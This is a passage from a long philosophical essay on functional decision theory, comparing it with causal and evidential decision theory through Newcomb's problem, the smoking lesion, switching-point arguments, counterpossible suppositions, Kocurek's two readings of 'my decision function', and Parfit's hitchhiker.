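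In the proposal's genetic example, the gene has a 99.9% correlation with two-boxing. The decider would one-box only if her gene matched her decision and she had evidence that the gene would change with the decision. She has no such evidence, so she follows CDT, takes both boxes and hopes she has the right gene. She smokes in the smoking lesion problem for the same reason.

### What the practical test leaves open

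The four steps need some repair. In the standard Newcomb's problem, someone who expects to one-box will be 99% sure that the opaque box is full. Under CDT, two-boxing is then worth $991,000, which is more than the $990,000 she expects from acting on the match, so at step four she goes back to two-boxing. The $991,000 figure wrongly ignores the match. If the match is real, two-boxing is worth only $11,000.

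The economy causes a similar problem. The proposal dismisses it because nobody has suggested a plausible match with the economy that a decider could exploit. But a boom worth $1 billion to her would outweigh the $1,000 in the other box if the probability that one-boxing would bring it about were more than one in a million. For every contrived match between one-boxing and a boom, however, there is an equally contrived one between one-boxing and a slump, and the two should cancel out. They can't cancel if she considers each match separately and acts on the most profitable. Both faults disappear if she values each act by averaging over all the candidate matches, as she would with uncertain dependence graphs.

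With that repair, pragmatic FDT answers much of MacAskill's objection, because once someone has fixed a relabelling, there is a right answer to whether a process would keep matching the decider on new inputs. But the coin-toss table shows that a match on inputs is not quite what the decider needs. In step three she assumes that choosing differently would also change what the other process does, which is false of a table already printed from coin tosses. Randomised trials help by showing whether predictions follow a change in how people decide, but they can't show directly what would have happened in her own case if her function had returned something else.

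Under this proposal, the right choice depends on what the decider can discover. People who differ in their ability to find matches may rightly decide differently, and a given person will be unable to find some real matches. Someone who faces an accurate psychologist but has no evidence that the psychologist modelled her may therefore rightly two-box, and she will probably leave with $1,000. This isn't a special defect of the proposal, since CDT also permits a patient to take a harmful pill if all her evidence indicates that it is safe. In both cases there can be a fact that the decider has missed, so the dependence on evidence doesn't imply that whether two processes compute the same function is a matter of interpretation.

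Differences in ability also matter when two deciders depend on each other. Suppose two near-copies face the twin prisoner's dilemma, and only one can discover that they reason alike. The other finds no match, follows CDT and defects, so the first gets nothing if she cooperates. Before she acts on the match, she has to check that her near-copy can find it too.

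## Does a small change in the predictor make the advice jump?

Many cases lie between a process unrelated to the decider's reasoning and an exact copy of that reasoning. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues against FDT with a sequence of Newcomb problems in which process S becomes more complicated and "agent-y" until it closely resembles a predictor making predictions. FDT recommends two boxes at the start and one at the end, so its advice must change somewhere between two neighbouring cases. MacAskill finds it very implausible that a tiny change in the physical makeup of S could affect whether someone ought to take one box or two.

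Heighn's first answer is that it makes no difference if S becomes more like an agent, just as it made no difference whether an agent read S. Even if S acquired goals, a memory and a good understanding of people, FDT would recommend two-boxing throughout, as long as the money still didn't depend on the decider's function.

This deals with the series as MacAskill describes it, but he could easily build a better one. The first machine would only test the decider for S, the last would run an exact copy of her decision function, and each machine in between would differ from its neighbours by a few lines of code. FDT's advice would have to change somewhere in this series.

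### Switching points in other theories

Demski replies in the comments on MacAskill's critique that every theory that maximises expected utility has switching points. If one act is worth 0.999 and another 1, one should choose the second, and a very small change in the values could reverse that advice. Another commenter, who worked at MIRI and had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*, gives the example of a traveller choosing the cheaper of two hotels. If the more expensive hotel cuts its price a penny at a time, at some point the traveller abruptly switches to it. Similarly, as a risk gradually increases, at some point insurance becomes worth buying.

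Demski adds that CDT's advice can switch where EDT's doesn't. If a coin determines which of two causal structures the decider faces, a slight change in the coin's bias could reverse CDT's advice without changing the correlations that EDT relies on. For example, the coin might determine whether a psychologist fills the opaque box before the decider chooses or a spy fills it after watching her choose, where each matches the money to her choice 99% of the time. A follower of EDT takes one box whatever the coin's bias. A follower of CDT believes her choice affects the money only if the spy fills the box, so with the standard payoffs she one-boxes if the chance of the spy is above about 0.102% and two-boxes if it is lower. Demski concludes that MacAskill's real complaint can't be about discontinuity, unless he finds CDT equally implausible.

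Heighn gives an example from Newcomb's problem itself. A small physical change could make a predictor slightly less accurate, and this could be enough to make two-boxing the better choice. To find the threshold, let *r* be the predictor's accuracy, and assume that the prediction certainly depends on the decider's function. With Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs, the expected utilities under FDT are:

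- One-boxing: *r* × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: (1 − *r*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

One-boxing is better when (2*r* − 1) × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, which is when *r* is above 50.05%, the same threshold as under EDT. At exactly that accuracy, each choice is worth $500,500. So FDT recommends one-boxing against a predictor that gets 5,006 guesses in 10,000 right and two-boxing against one that gets 5,004 right, a difference that a single worn component could make if the predictor is a machine.

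Lewis (1979) had already observed that Newcomb's problem doesn't need a very reliable predictor. He wrote that a replica of the decider can match her more or less closely, and that even a poor replica may have some power to predict her.

The threshold is so low only because the opaque box may hold a thousand times as much as the transparent one. Bentham's Bulldog uses a version in which the opaque box holds $2,000 or nothing and the other box holds $1,000. In that version, FDT recommends one-boxing only if the predictor is more than 75% accurate.

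### When the decider is unsure about dependence

The accuracy threshold assumes that the decider knows the prediction depends on her function. Another commenter on MacAskill's critique considers a decider who doesn't know whether she is in Newcomb's problem or something like the smoking lesion problem. As Newcomb's problem becomes more likely, the value of one-boxing rises and the value of two-boxing falls, until one-boxing becomes the better choice.

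The commenter gives no figures, but we can calculate them from the standard payoffs. Let *q* be her credence, or degree of belief, that the prediction depends on her function and has accuracy *r*. If it doesn't depend on her function, the opaque box is full with chance *c*, whatever she chooses.

- One-boxing: *q* × *r* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *q*) × *c* × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: *q* × (1 − *r*) × $1,000,000 + (1 − *q*) × *c* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

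The part that contains *c* is the same in both lines, so she doesn't need to know how often the box would be full without dependence. One-boxing is better when

*q*(2*r* − 1) > 0.001

If *r* is 0.99, *q* must be above 0.001 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.102%. This is the same as the 1 in 980 threshold for uncertain dependence graphs and the chance of a spy at which CDT switches. The following table assumes that *c* is 50%.

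| Credence that the prediction depends on her function | One-boxing | Two-boxing | Advantage of one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $500,000 | $501,000 | −$1,000 |
| 0.1% | $500,490 | $500,510 | −$20 |
| 0.2% | $500,980 | $500,020 | $960 |
| 50% | $745,000 | $256,000 | $489,000 |
| 100% | $990,000 | $11,000 | $979,000 |

With the smaller payoffs that Bentham's Bulldog uses, a decider's credence in dependence would have to be above 51% to justify one-boxing. A decider who was unsure about dependence could no longer one-box just to be safe.

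This calculation goes further than the commenter did, and it treats doubt about dependence as ordinary uncertainty. Bentham's Bulldog would reject that. He can say how likely a person similar to him is to cooperate given that he cooperates himself, but EDT uses that sort of conditional probability, and FDT is supposed to need something else. He sees no fact about whether his brother's algorithm, or even that of an almost exact copy of him, would have given a different output if his own had. If there is no such fact, there is nothing for a 0.2% credence in dependence to be about.

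A defender can answer him for some cases. If the decider doesn't know whether a machine tests for S or runs a copy of her function, an engineer could settle the question by reading the code. It is much less clear what would settle the question about the brother. The formula is therefore easier to defend when she is unsure which of two well-understood predictors she faces than when she knows everything about a predictor except whether to count it as computing her function.

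### Acts, values and dependence

The replies about hotels, insurance and accuracy explain why a recommended act can change suddenly. When someone has only two options, the advice has to switch from one to the other. But her expected utilities can still change smoothly, as they do in the table, and near the switching point her choice hardly matters. With a credence of 0.1%, one-boxing by mistake costs her $20 in expectation.

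Sometimes the expected utilities jump as well. Suppose the decider knows that a machine fills the box by testing for S, but that adding one line of code would make it run a copy of her function instead. Adding that line changes one-boxing from $1,000 worse than two-boxing to $979,000 better. This is unlike the case of hotel prices that change by pennies. The expected utilities jump because the line makes the box's contents depend on her function's output, and she knows this.

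The advice, the expected utilities and the dependence need not all jump together. Suppose the machines in the improved series are numbered from 0 to 1,000, and the money starts to depend on the decider's function at exactly one step, with 99% accuracy from then on. If she thinks each of the thousand steps is equally likely to be the one, her credence in dependence is 0.1% for machine 1, 0.2% for machine 2, and so on. She takes both boxes from machines 0 and 1, and one box from every later machine.

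If the real change comes at machine 600, her advice switches 598 machines too early, and her expected utilities never jump. Because she doesn't know where the change is, she gives up $1,000 at each machine from 2 to 599 and gets nothing for it. If an engineer told her where the change was, she would switch at machine 600, and her expected utilities would jump there too.

That leaves the jump in dependence, which most of the replies don't address. Heighn comes closest in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #5*. Heighn grants for the sake of argument that an observer could work out the decider's whole procedure from S, and says the supposed discontinuity is then just the difference between having subjunctive dependence and not having it. People may object to giving dependence this role, but Heighn thinks that calling the difference an implausible discontinuity adds little to the objection.

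A better defence of FDT is that an equally small physical change can reverse CDT's advice too. Suppose the spy watches the decider's choice from another building and fills the box by sending a signal down a cable. A follower of CDT takes one box. If she knows that someone has already made a one-millimetre cut in the cable, she takes both, because one-boxing goes from $979,000 better than two-boxing to $1,000 worse. Nobody would find this implausible, because the cut stops her choice from affecting the money. So it is no objection to FDT merely that a tiny change can reverse its advice.

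MacAskill can still object that we know what it takes for a cable to carry a signal, but not what it takes for a half-finished copy to compute someone's function. But that problem would remain even if FDT's advice never jumped.

In many series, the dependence might not jump anyway. Lewis's imperfect replicas suggest a series in which each machine is a slightly better copy of the decider than the last. The earliest are so crude that a change in her function's output would hardly alter the chance that they fill the box, and later ones match her more and more closely. With these payoffs, she should one-box once the chance of a full box would be more than 0.1 percentage points higher if her function returned "one box" than if it returned "both". She can apply this test without deciding which machine is the first to count as computing her function, but she still needs to know what each machine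 would have done if her function had returned something else.

### A scale of predictors

The decision theorist who proposed pragmatic FDT in 2026 accepts that the advice jumps, and says the problem is even worse than MacAskill thought because the advice can switch more than once and in either direction. Under pragmatic FDT, the advice should switch wherever a match that the decider can exploit appears, disappears or changes. The proposal illustrates this with a scale of four cases.

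MacAskill's predictor, at the bottom, goes only by nationality and expects Scots to one-box. The decider takes both boxes. The proposal adds that Scots might one-box because they follow something like FDT, but that this wouldn't make one-boxing right for them. A Scot who realises how crude the predictor is will take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000. If enough Scots did this and the predictor kept his statistics up to date, he would stop putting the million in their boxes.

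The next predictor is a perceptive human with a good instinct for who will one-box. Here the decider's reasoning does have some connection with the prediction. She would like to convey that she will one-box if he is perceptive enough to see that she will, and two-box otherwise, but this is hard to convey to someone who doesn't know her well. Under the proposal, she will usually take both boxes and he will usually predict it, which leaves her with $1,000.

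With the standard payoffs, this advice is hard to justify. If the human's guess matches her decision only 55% of the time, one-boxing is worth $550,000 and two-boxing $451,000. Two-boxing would be right if he would guess "both" whatever she decided, perhaps because he thinks everyone is greedy. It would also be right with the smaller payoffs, which make one-boxing worth $1,100 and two-boxing $1,900. But the proposal mentions neither condition, and the limits of gut instinct aren't enough to explain the verdict.

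The third predictor runs a full simulation of the decider, and she takes one box because the simulation will do the same. The proposal therefore puts the first switch in its advice between the perceptive human and the simulator. It is right that the advice changes because the decider can now rely on the simulation's choice matching hers, but it puts the change too high on the scale. When a million dollars is at stake, she should switch as soon as the predictor's guesses depend on her decision enough to match it slightly more often than chance.

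In the last case the predictor is the same, but the decider can now tell whether she is in the simulation. Her best policy is to one-box if she is simulated and two-box if she is real. The simulation's choice gets the box filled, and the real decider takes $1,001,000. FDT can explain this too. The $1,000,000 depends on what her function returns for the input "simulated", so returning "both" for the input "real" costs her nothing.

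She has to be very good at telling the difference, because she is risking $1,000,000 to gain $1,000. Suppose that the simulator is otherwise perfect, and that she and her simulation each judge their situation correctly with probability *d*. Trying to trick the predictor is then worth *d* × $1,001,000, while always one-boxing is worth $1,000,000, so she should try it only if *d* is above about 99.9%. The advice switches at that point, but the two policies are equally good there, as the two hotels are when their prices meet.

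This second switch doesn't bear directly on MacAskill's series, in which only the predictor changes. Here the decider has changed, and the simulator has gone from always right about her to always wrong. A better predictor could make the simulation indistinguishable from reality, or could work out what she would do once she was sure she was real. She would then go back to taking one box.

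## Must the decider be an agent that knows its own decision function?

Two calculators can depend on the same function, so subjunctive dependence doesn't require an agent. But FDT is meant to guide choices, and a calculator can't use such guidance. Besides computing a function, a decider must compare what would follow from each of her options and pick the one she values most. Whether she must also know which function she computes is a further question.

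A system can have some of these abilities without the others. A printed table of a woman's past choices pairs situations with acts just as she does, but it doesn't weigh options. A chess program weighs moves by scoring the positions they lead to, and it can do this without a description of its own code. Levinstein and Soares think of a decider as an instance of a decision algorithm combined with credences (degrees of belief) and utilities. That description covers computing and weighing but doesn't mention self-knowledge.

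### Weighing options without self-knowledge

*Smoking Lesion Steelman*, a post on decision theory, describes robots that weigh options without knowing what they want. Half of them like smoking and half don't. One part of each robot holds its beliefs, which include nothing about its own values, and another part combines those beliefs with its values to score its options. The robot can't observe this calculation. Smoking is worth 10 to a robot that likes it and −1 to any other. A hunter with a list of serial numbers destroys every robot that likes smoking, whether or not it smokes, and a destroyed robot loses 100.

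A robot that likes smoking and follows CDT will smoke, because smoking is worth 10 more to it whether or not it is on the list. A robot that follows EDT nearly always refrains, because smoking would be evidence that the hunter is coming. By one commenter's formula, if robots that don't like smoking smoke by accident 1% of the time, those that like it smoke only about 1.5% of the time. A robot that follows FDT should smoke, since the hunter's list doesn't depend on what its function returns. So a robot can get good advice from FDT without knowing its own preferences, and therefore without knowing exactly which function it runs.

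Ignorance can still lead a robot to the worse choice. Another commenter changed the payoffs so that a robot that likes smoking gains 10 from smoking if the hunter is going to kill it and loses 90 if he isn't. Refraining is worth 0 either way. This robot would gain 10 by smoking, because the hunter kills every robot that likes smoking. But if the robot follows CDT and thinks there is a 50% chance that it likes smoking, it calculates the expected value of smoking as 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 90 = −40, and refrains. A third commenter thought this was the right choice for a robot with no better information.

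FDT gives a different result if we use Yudkowsky and Soares's formal model of the smoking lesion problem, in which each set of preferences has its own decision function. Setting the smoke-lover's function to "smoke" changes what the robot does only if it is a smoke-lover, and in that case the hunter is coming anyway. If the other robots would refrain, "smoke" is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 and "refrain" is worth 0, so the robot smokes without having discovered what it likes. Its procedure is built to set the variable for whichever function it is running, even though, they write, the decider has no "introspective access to the point of intervention".

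A decider can refer to its own decision function without knowing which function it is, just as someone lost in a forest can say "here" and refer to the right place without being able to find it on a map. When Yudkowsky and Soares's decider asks, "What if this very decision process produced a different conclusion?", the words "this very decision process" refer to the right process in the same way.

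### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

Suppose a woman's decision function returns "one box" in Newcomb's problem. To evaluate two-boxing, she has to imagine that the same function returns "both" for the same input. But what a function returns for a given input is a mathematical fact, like the sum of 6288 and 1048, so this function couldn't have returned anything else. So the statement "If this function returned 'both', the opaque box would probably be empty" is a *counterpossible*, a conditional whose "if" part is impossible.

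On the standard philosophical account, an ordinary counterfactual such as "If I had missed the train, I would have been late" is true if the speaker is late in the possible situations where she misses the train and that are otherwise most like the actual one. When the "if" part is impossible, there are no such situations, and the account counts the conditional as true whatever its "then" part says. It would be true both that two-boxing would leave the woman with an empty box and that it would leave her with a full one, so she couldn't use such conditionals to compare her options.

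Yudkowsky and Soares say FDT's main drawback relative to CDT is that there is no satisfactory account of counterpossibles, but they consider this a technical difficulty rather than a philosophical one. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. A follower of FDT has an easier task, because she only needs to know how things like predictions would change if her function had a different output. People can already, to some extent, notice when someone is predicting them and think about how their acts relate to the prediction.

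The mathematicians' example helps less than it seems to. Nobody knows whether the twin prime conjecture is true, so mathematicians who suppose it false are exploring a real possibility. A decider is in the same position while she is deliberating. But Yudkowsky and Soares want her to be able to ask what two-boxing would lead to, even when she is almost certain that her function returns "one box". They compare this to asking how elliptic curves would behave if Fermat's last theorem, which mathematicians have proved, were false.

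*Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* describes a method that relies only on the decider's uncertainty about which act she will take. For each act, she asks what must follow if she takes it, and she doesn't have to suppose anything impossible. The "if" here is the material conditional, which is false only when its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false. This means it is true whenever its "if" part is false, so once she has proved that she will take one box, she can also prove that if she takes both she will get a billion dollars. The method therefore works only while she doesn't know too much about her own choice.

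In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argue that a decision theory for generally intelligent agents that are part of their own environment needs counterpossibles. They discuss two attempts to formalise counterpossibles, one using graphs and the other using a search for proofs.

Yudkowsky and Soares deny that this kind of difficulty is peculiar to FDT. If the world is deterministic, a follower of CDT can perform only one act, yet she imagines performing others. They argue that if it is a delusion to think we control the output of a function, it is also a delusion to think we control our own movements. They add that CDT also requires its followers to imagine something impossible, namely that their act changes while the output of their decision function stays the same.

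Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, rejects the last claim. When a causal decision theorist imagines taking one box, he says, she imagines her decision function returning "one box". In a deterministic world, this would require a different past or a small breach of physical law, but not different mathematics. So Yudkowsky and Soares may be right that the two theories have the same trouble with control, but it doesn't follow that CDT shares FDT's trouble with impossible suppositions.

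### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz first considers how mathematicians reason from false suppositions. To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one and derive a contradiction. They accept "if A were the case, B would be the case" whenever B follows mathematically from A. But anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT's followers reasoned this way, they would conclude that if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars and a round square.

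His second worry is that the decider's probabilities may become incoherent. After supposing that her function returns "both", she should presumably still be certain of basic arithmetic, since otherwise she couldn't calculate anything. But basic arithmetic may entail that the function returns "one box". She would then give probability 1 to the axioms of arithmetic and also to something they rule out, which no classical probability function allows. This also threatens Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a theorem by James Joyce applies to FDT as well as CDT. The theorem derives expected-utility reasoning from simpler conditions on preference and belief, and it assumes that probabilities remain coherent after a supposition.

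Schwarz also asks what else the decider should hold fixed. Suppose she chooses between tea and coffee on Monday and faces Newcomb's problem on Tuesday. If supposing that her function returns "coffee" on Monday also meant supposing that it returns "both" on Tuesday instead of "one box", coffee would look $979,000 worse than tea. She would order tea even if she preferred coffee, because of a choice in an unrelated problem. Schwarz says that even when such suppositions are possible, we have no good models of how to suppose something so general, as opposed to a particular event at a particular time.

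Yudkowsky and Soares's graphs avoid the tea problem by using a separate variable for each input. But one of their examples requires different inputs to be linked. A woman would gain the equivalent of $1,000,000 from getting fit, which takes a few dozen visits to the gym, but she values skipping a visit at $1,000. A follower of CDT always skips, because going today is neither necessary nor sufficient for going later. A follower of FDT goes, because she sees no relevant difference between this week's decision and next week's and concludes that she will make the same choice both times.

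Strictly speaking, the two weeks give her function different inputs, since the dates and her memories differ. So she has to treat next week's output as changing with this week's, but Monday's drink must not affect Tuesday's boxes. The graph can represent both cases correctly, but only once someone decides which differences between inputs matter. Levinstein and Soares admit that a full statement of FDT needs a notion of similarity between algorithms and an account of impossible suppositions.

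Schwarz suggests a supposition that could be true, "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". Some possible people choose A, and an agent can suppose that she is one of them without supposing that any mathematics is false. A predictor who studied such an agent would have foreseen A. She might not be following FDT in the situation she imagines, but Schwarz doesn't see why that should matter. He says that Yudkowsky and Soares, without explaining why, assume she is certain that she follows FDT and hold this fixed under every supposition.

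His version also requires the decider to imagine fewer changes to the world. If she supposes that FDT recommends A, she has to suppose that everyone who ever followed FDT in the same situation chose A. In Schwarz's case about whether to have children, that includes her own father. If she supposes only that she is the kind of person who chooses A, she imagines changes to herself and whatever depends on her.

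### Imagining a different function

Schwarz's suggestion resembles the variant of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares rejected, in which the decider asks what would happen if she used a different function. Let *d* be the function she actually uses, and *f* one that takes one box. If the predictor still predicts *d*, switching to *f* doesn't change the money in the boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that she must imagine predictors of *d* predicting as if *d* behaved like *f*, which again requires her to suppose something mathematically false.

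This argument depends on how the predictor knows about *d*. Suppose a psychologist examined the decider last week. If the decider had been using *f* all along, the psychologist would have found *f* and predicted what *f* returns. This scenario is possible, so Schwarz's supposition is enough to support one-boxing.

The argument is stronger against a predictor who never examines the agent. In a town where everybody uses *d*, a predictor could work out on paper what *d* returns in Newcomb's problem and fill every resident's box accordingly. If one resident had used *f* instead, the predictor would still have assumed that she used *d* and filled her box the same way. A resident who reasons in Schwarz's way therefore finds two-boxing $1,000 better. But if *d* itself reasons in this way, it returns "both", and all the boxes are empty. A resident can find a reason to take one box only by supposing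 that *d* itself returned something else.

### Kocurek's two readings

Kocurek separates these two kinds of supposition. He writes FDT's expected utility as

FDT(Δ, *a*) = Σ P(*s* ‖ argmaxₓ δ(Δ, *x*) = *a*) × V(*a*, *s*)

where

- Δ is the decision situation, which includes the decider's probabilities, options and utilities;
- *a* is the option that she is evaluating, and *s* ranges over the possible states of the world;
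- V(*a*, *s*) is the utility of doing *a* in state *s*;
- δ is her decision algorithm, represented as a function that gives each option *x* an expected value in Δ;
- "argmaxₓ δ(Δ, *x*) = *a*" means that δ gives *a* a higher value than any other option; and
- P(*s* ‖ *A*) is the probability of *s* after "imaging" on *A*, which Kocurek treats for simplicity as the probability that *s* would be the case if *A* were.

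His formula for CDT is the same except that it images on the decider's doing *a*. He uses counterfactuals where Yudkowsky and Soares use graphs, but this makes no difference to his argument, which is about what δ refers to.

The solar system has eight planets. Suppose someone asks what would follow if the number of planets were odd. If "the number of planets" refers to the number eight itself, she is asking what would follow if eight were odd, and eight cannot be odd. If it refers to however many planets there happen to be, she is asking about a solar system with, say, seven planets, which is possible.

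"My decision function" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean *this very function*, the one that the decider actually has, which is how Yudkowsky and Soares and Levinstein and Soares use δ. Then supposing that it returns something else is supposing a mathematical falsehood. It can also mean *whatever function I have*, which could be one function in one possible situation and another in a different one. Then supposing that it returns something else is just supposing that she reasons differently. (Philosophers call the two readings *de re* and *de dicto*.)

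Kocurek argues that the "whatever function I have" reading is enough to produce the verdicts that FDT's defenders want in the standard cases. Under it, people should still take one box in Newcomb's problem, smoke in the smoking lesion problem, and stay in Damascus when Death has predicted where they will go. He also thinks it suits human beings better, because most people can't observe their own decision-making well enough to know which function describes it. If someone isn't certain that a function *f* represents how she decides, he says, what would happen if *f* had a different output is irrelevant. Her calculation should instead reflect her uncertainty about which function she has.

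### Counterfactual Robustness

The two readings give the same results if the decider meets a condition that Kocurek calls Counterfactual Robustness. Write *m* for "whatever function I have" and keep δ for the function she actually has. The condition is that, for every option *a*,

P(*m* = δ ‖ *m* puts *a* first) = P(*m* = δ ‖ δ puts *a* first) = 1

In other words, she is certain that she would still have the same function whichever option her function favoured. Under this condition, if she supposes that whatever function she has puts two-boxing first, she is certain that it is still δ, so she must also suppose that δ puts two-boxing first. If she starts by supposing that δ puts two-boxing first, she is certain that δ is still her function, so whatever function she has puts two-boxing first. Since each supposition makes the other certain, they lead to the same probabilities for everything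 else. (This step needs a few further assumptions, such as that the probabilities remain coherent after a supposition, and Kocurek considers them modest.)

Most people don't meet this condition. Someone who wonders what would have happened if she had taken both boxes usually imagines having been greedier or having accepted a different argument, rather than having the same decision function with a different output. Kocurek allows exceptions. A person might learn what her algorithm is through years of therapy or a series of invasive brain scans, and a decision theorist might be so convinced of one theory that she is certain she would use it whatever it recommended.

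The condition may fit artificial agents better, because some may have access to their own source code. Kocurek points out that FDT was originally developed for such agents. He also notes that FDT's defenders often talk about what *FDT* recommends instead of what a decider's own algorithm recommends, which suggests that they have in mind deciders who know their algorithm is FDT.

But knowing one's source code isn't enough to meet the condition. A program that has read its own code might reasonably think that if it had chosen differently, it would have been because its programmers had written different code. Similarly, a woman who knows that she lives in Paris may still think that she would have lived elsewhere if she had taken a different job. Kocurek notes that Counterfactual Robustness conflicts with the philosopher Daniel Nolan's principle that any possible situation is closer to the actual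 one than any impossible situation is. Someone who accepts that principle and supposes that her function returns "both" will always imagine a different function before different mathematics, however well she knows her own code.

The "this very function" reading doesn't require self-knowledge either. We can know that two sealed envelopes contain copies of the same letter without having read it. Similarly, a woman can have good evidence that a psychologist has modelled her reasoning accurately without being able to describe that reasoning. She can refer to her function as "this one" and ask what would follow if it and the psychologist's copy returned "both". Kocurek is probably right that people seldom think this way, but not knowing their own functions doesn't prevent them from doing so. FDT requires a decider who can weigh options and refer to the process weighing them, but she needn't know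 which function that process computes, though on this reading she still has to suppose something impossible.

### Keeping the probabilities coherent

Kocurek thinks even this problem is solvable. He lists several existing accounts of counterpossibles. Some add impossible situations to the standard account of counterfactuals, some add mathematical facts to causal models, and some treat an impossible supposition as a change in how we use words. The last kind is his own, and he uses it to answer Schwarz's worry about incoherent probabilities.

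Kocurek's answer starts by distinguishing a thinker's language from that of the theorist who describes her. An intuitionistic logician rejects the classical rule that "*A* or not *A*" is always true. A theorist who reasons classically can still describe the logician's probabilities, as long as he doesn't confuse her "not" with his own. Kocurek therefore uses two sets of symbols. The theorist's −, ∩ and ∪ always have their classical meanings of "not", "and" and "or", while the thinker's ¬, ∧ and ∨ mean whatever she uses them to mean.

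The laws of probability apply to the theorist's symbols. For the logician, P(*A* ∪ −*A*) is 1, as the laws require, even if P(*A* ∨ ¬*A*) is less than 1. If someone imagines that a contradiction is true, and P* gives her probabilities under that supposition, then P*(*A* ∧ ¬*A*) = 1. But P*(*A* ∩ −*A*) is still 0, because she is now using "and" or "not" so that her sentence is true, while the theorist's symbols keep their meanings. Her probabilities are therefore coherent even though the supposition, in its ordinary meaning, is impossible.

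A follower of FDT can do something similar. When she supposes that δ returns "both", she temporarily reinterprets some of her terms so that the supposition is true. To find out whether the opaque box would be empty, she considers pairs of a situation and an interpretation that make the supposition true, and checks whether "the box is empty" is also true in them. The supposition no longer implies every conclusion, because many such pairs make the "if" part of a conditional true and the "then" part false.

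Kocurek doesn't claim this is a complete theory. There are a vast number of possible interpretations, and which are reasonable depends on the context. In Newcomb's problem, the choice of interpretation determines the advice. If the decider reinterprets "δ" both where it describes her own reasoning and where it describes the predictor's model, the opaque box is empty if she two-boxes. If she reinterprets it only where it describes her own reasoning, the prediction stays the same, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. The laws of probability allow either interpretation. Kocurek's proposal therefore answers Schwarz's charge of incoherence, but the decider still has to know which things depend on her function, as she did when she needed a graph. He suggests that artificial agents could learn from experience which dependencies are worth tracking, but admits that an account of how to assess them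 would be more satisfying.

### A lesion that shapes the decision function

The "whatever function I have" reading avoids counterpossibles, which gives FDT's defenders a reason to adopt it, but it may not give the verdict they want when a lesion affects which function a woman has. If she supposes that her function returns "refrain", she imagines having a different function, and the most natural explanation might be that she never had the lesion. If half of all women have the lesion, and the function returns "smoke" for 99% of those with it and 1% of those without it, then with the usual payoffs and cancer rates, refraining would be worth $980,200 and smoking $20,800. She would therefore refrain, as EDT recommends.

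Kocurek avoids this result by pointing out that a decision algorithm doesn't cause or explain a lesion present from birth. When the decider imagines having a different function, she should therefore keep the lesion fixed and change only what comes after it. Her chance of having the lesion remains 50% either way, so she smokes. The rule also works for the ordinary Newcomb's problem, because the psychologist examines her after her function has formed, so a different function would have led to a different prediction.

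The rule gives the right result for a clerk who fills the opaque box whenever he finds process S in the decider. Even if S shapes her whole way of deciding, she holds S fixed, so the clerk does the same thing whatever she supposes about her function. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more to her, and FDT also recommends it on the "this very function" reading.

The more difficult case is the more capable observer, who reads in S the genetic code for her whole way of reasoning about boxes and works through its steps on paper. Heighn conceded that this case would be equivalent to Newcomb's problem. It is equivalent on the "this very function" reading, because if the function returned "one box", the observer's calculation would too.

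On the "whatever function I have" reading, she imagines having a different function while her genes stay the same. The observer would read the same genes and make the same prediction, so she should take both boxes. She would have a reason to one-box if she imagined her genes changing along with her function. But then she should also imagine the lesion changing in the smoking case, so she would refrain from smoking. She would also one-box for the clerk.

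| Case | This very function | Whatever function I have, with S or the lesion fixed | Whatever function I have, with S or the lesion free to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lesion shapes her function and causes cancer | Smoke | Smoke | Refrain |
| A clerk tests for S | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box |
| A psychologist examines her | One box | One box | One box |
| An observer works out her function's output from S | One box | Both boxes | One box |

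Only the "this very function" reading gives FDT's verdict in all four rows. Kocurek's claim holds for the standard cases, where the predictor learns about the decider from the decider herself. It fails when the predictor works from something that came before her function and determined it. No one can yet do this with human genes, but anyone who reads a program's source code and works out its choice before it runs is in the observer's position. The "whatever function I have" reading is therefore least adequate for the artificial agents that Kocurek thought might need the other reading.

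A defender of that reading could accept two-boxing here, arguing that the observer has read only her genes and that her choice won't change them. But if her genes make her reason this way, the observer will discover that when he works through the steps, and he will almost certainly leave her box empty.

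## Are the verdicts right when the dependence is agreed?

Replacing agency with dependence answers MacAskill's complaint about process S. It does not help when everyone agrees that the predictor computed the decider's function. Critics have devised several such cases in which, under FDT, people should give up money, a leg or their lives even after learning that they can no longer gain anything by doing so.

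### Paying for a rescue that has already happened

The mildest case is the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem, where a follower of FDT sees the million and leaves the $1,000 next to it. Someone who finds this silly may feel differently about Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a woman is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the deal, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether someone is lying, and she leaves behind anyone she thinks is lying. Dying would be as bad for the hitchhiker as losing $1,000,000. The hitchhiker is now at a cash machine in the city and must decide whether to pay.

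A follower of CDT keeps the money, because paying can't cause a rescue that is already over. A follower of EDT keeps it too, because she already knows she is in the city and paying would give her no further evidence of that. A follower of FDT pays, because the driver was estimating what the hitchhiker's function returns for the input "safe in the city", and if it returned "keep the money", the hitchhiker would probably still be in the desert.

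The payoffs match those of the transparent boxes exactly, apart from a constant.

| Parfit's hitchhiker | Payoff | Transparent boxes | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescued, keeps the money | $0 | Box full, takes both | $1,001,000 |
| Rescued, pays | −$1,000 | Box full, leaves the $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Dies in the desert | −$1,000,000 | Box empty, takes the $1,000 | $1,000 |

Each outcome in the box problem is worth $1,001,000 more than the corresponding outcome in the hitchhiker problem, and adding the same amount to every outcome never changes which choice is best. On average, a hitchhiker who would pay loses $10,990 and one who wouldn't loses $990,000. With $1,001,000 added, these losses become gains of $990,010 and $11,000, which are the average payoffs for leaving and taking the $1,000.

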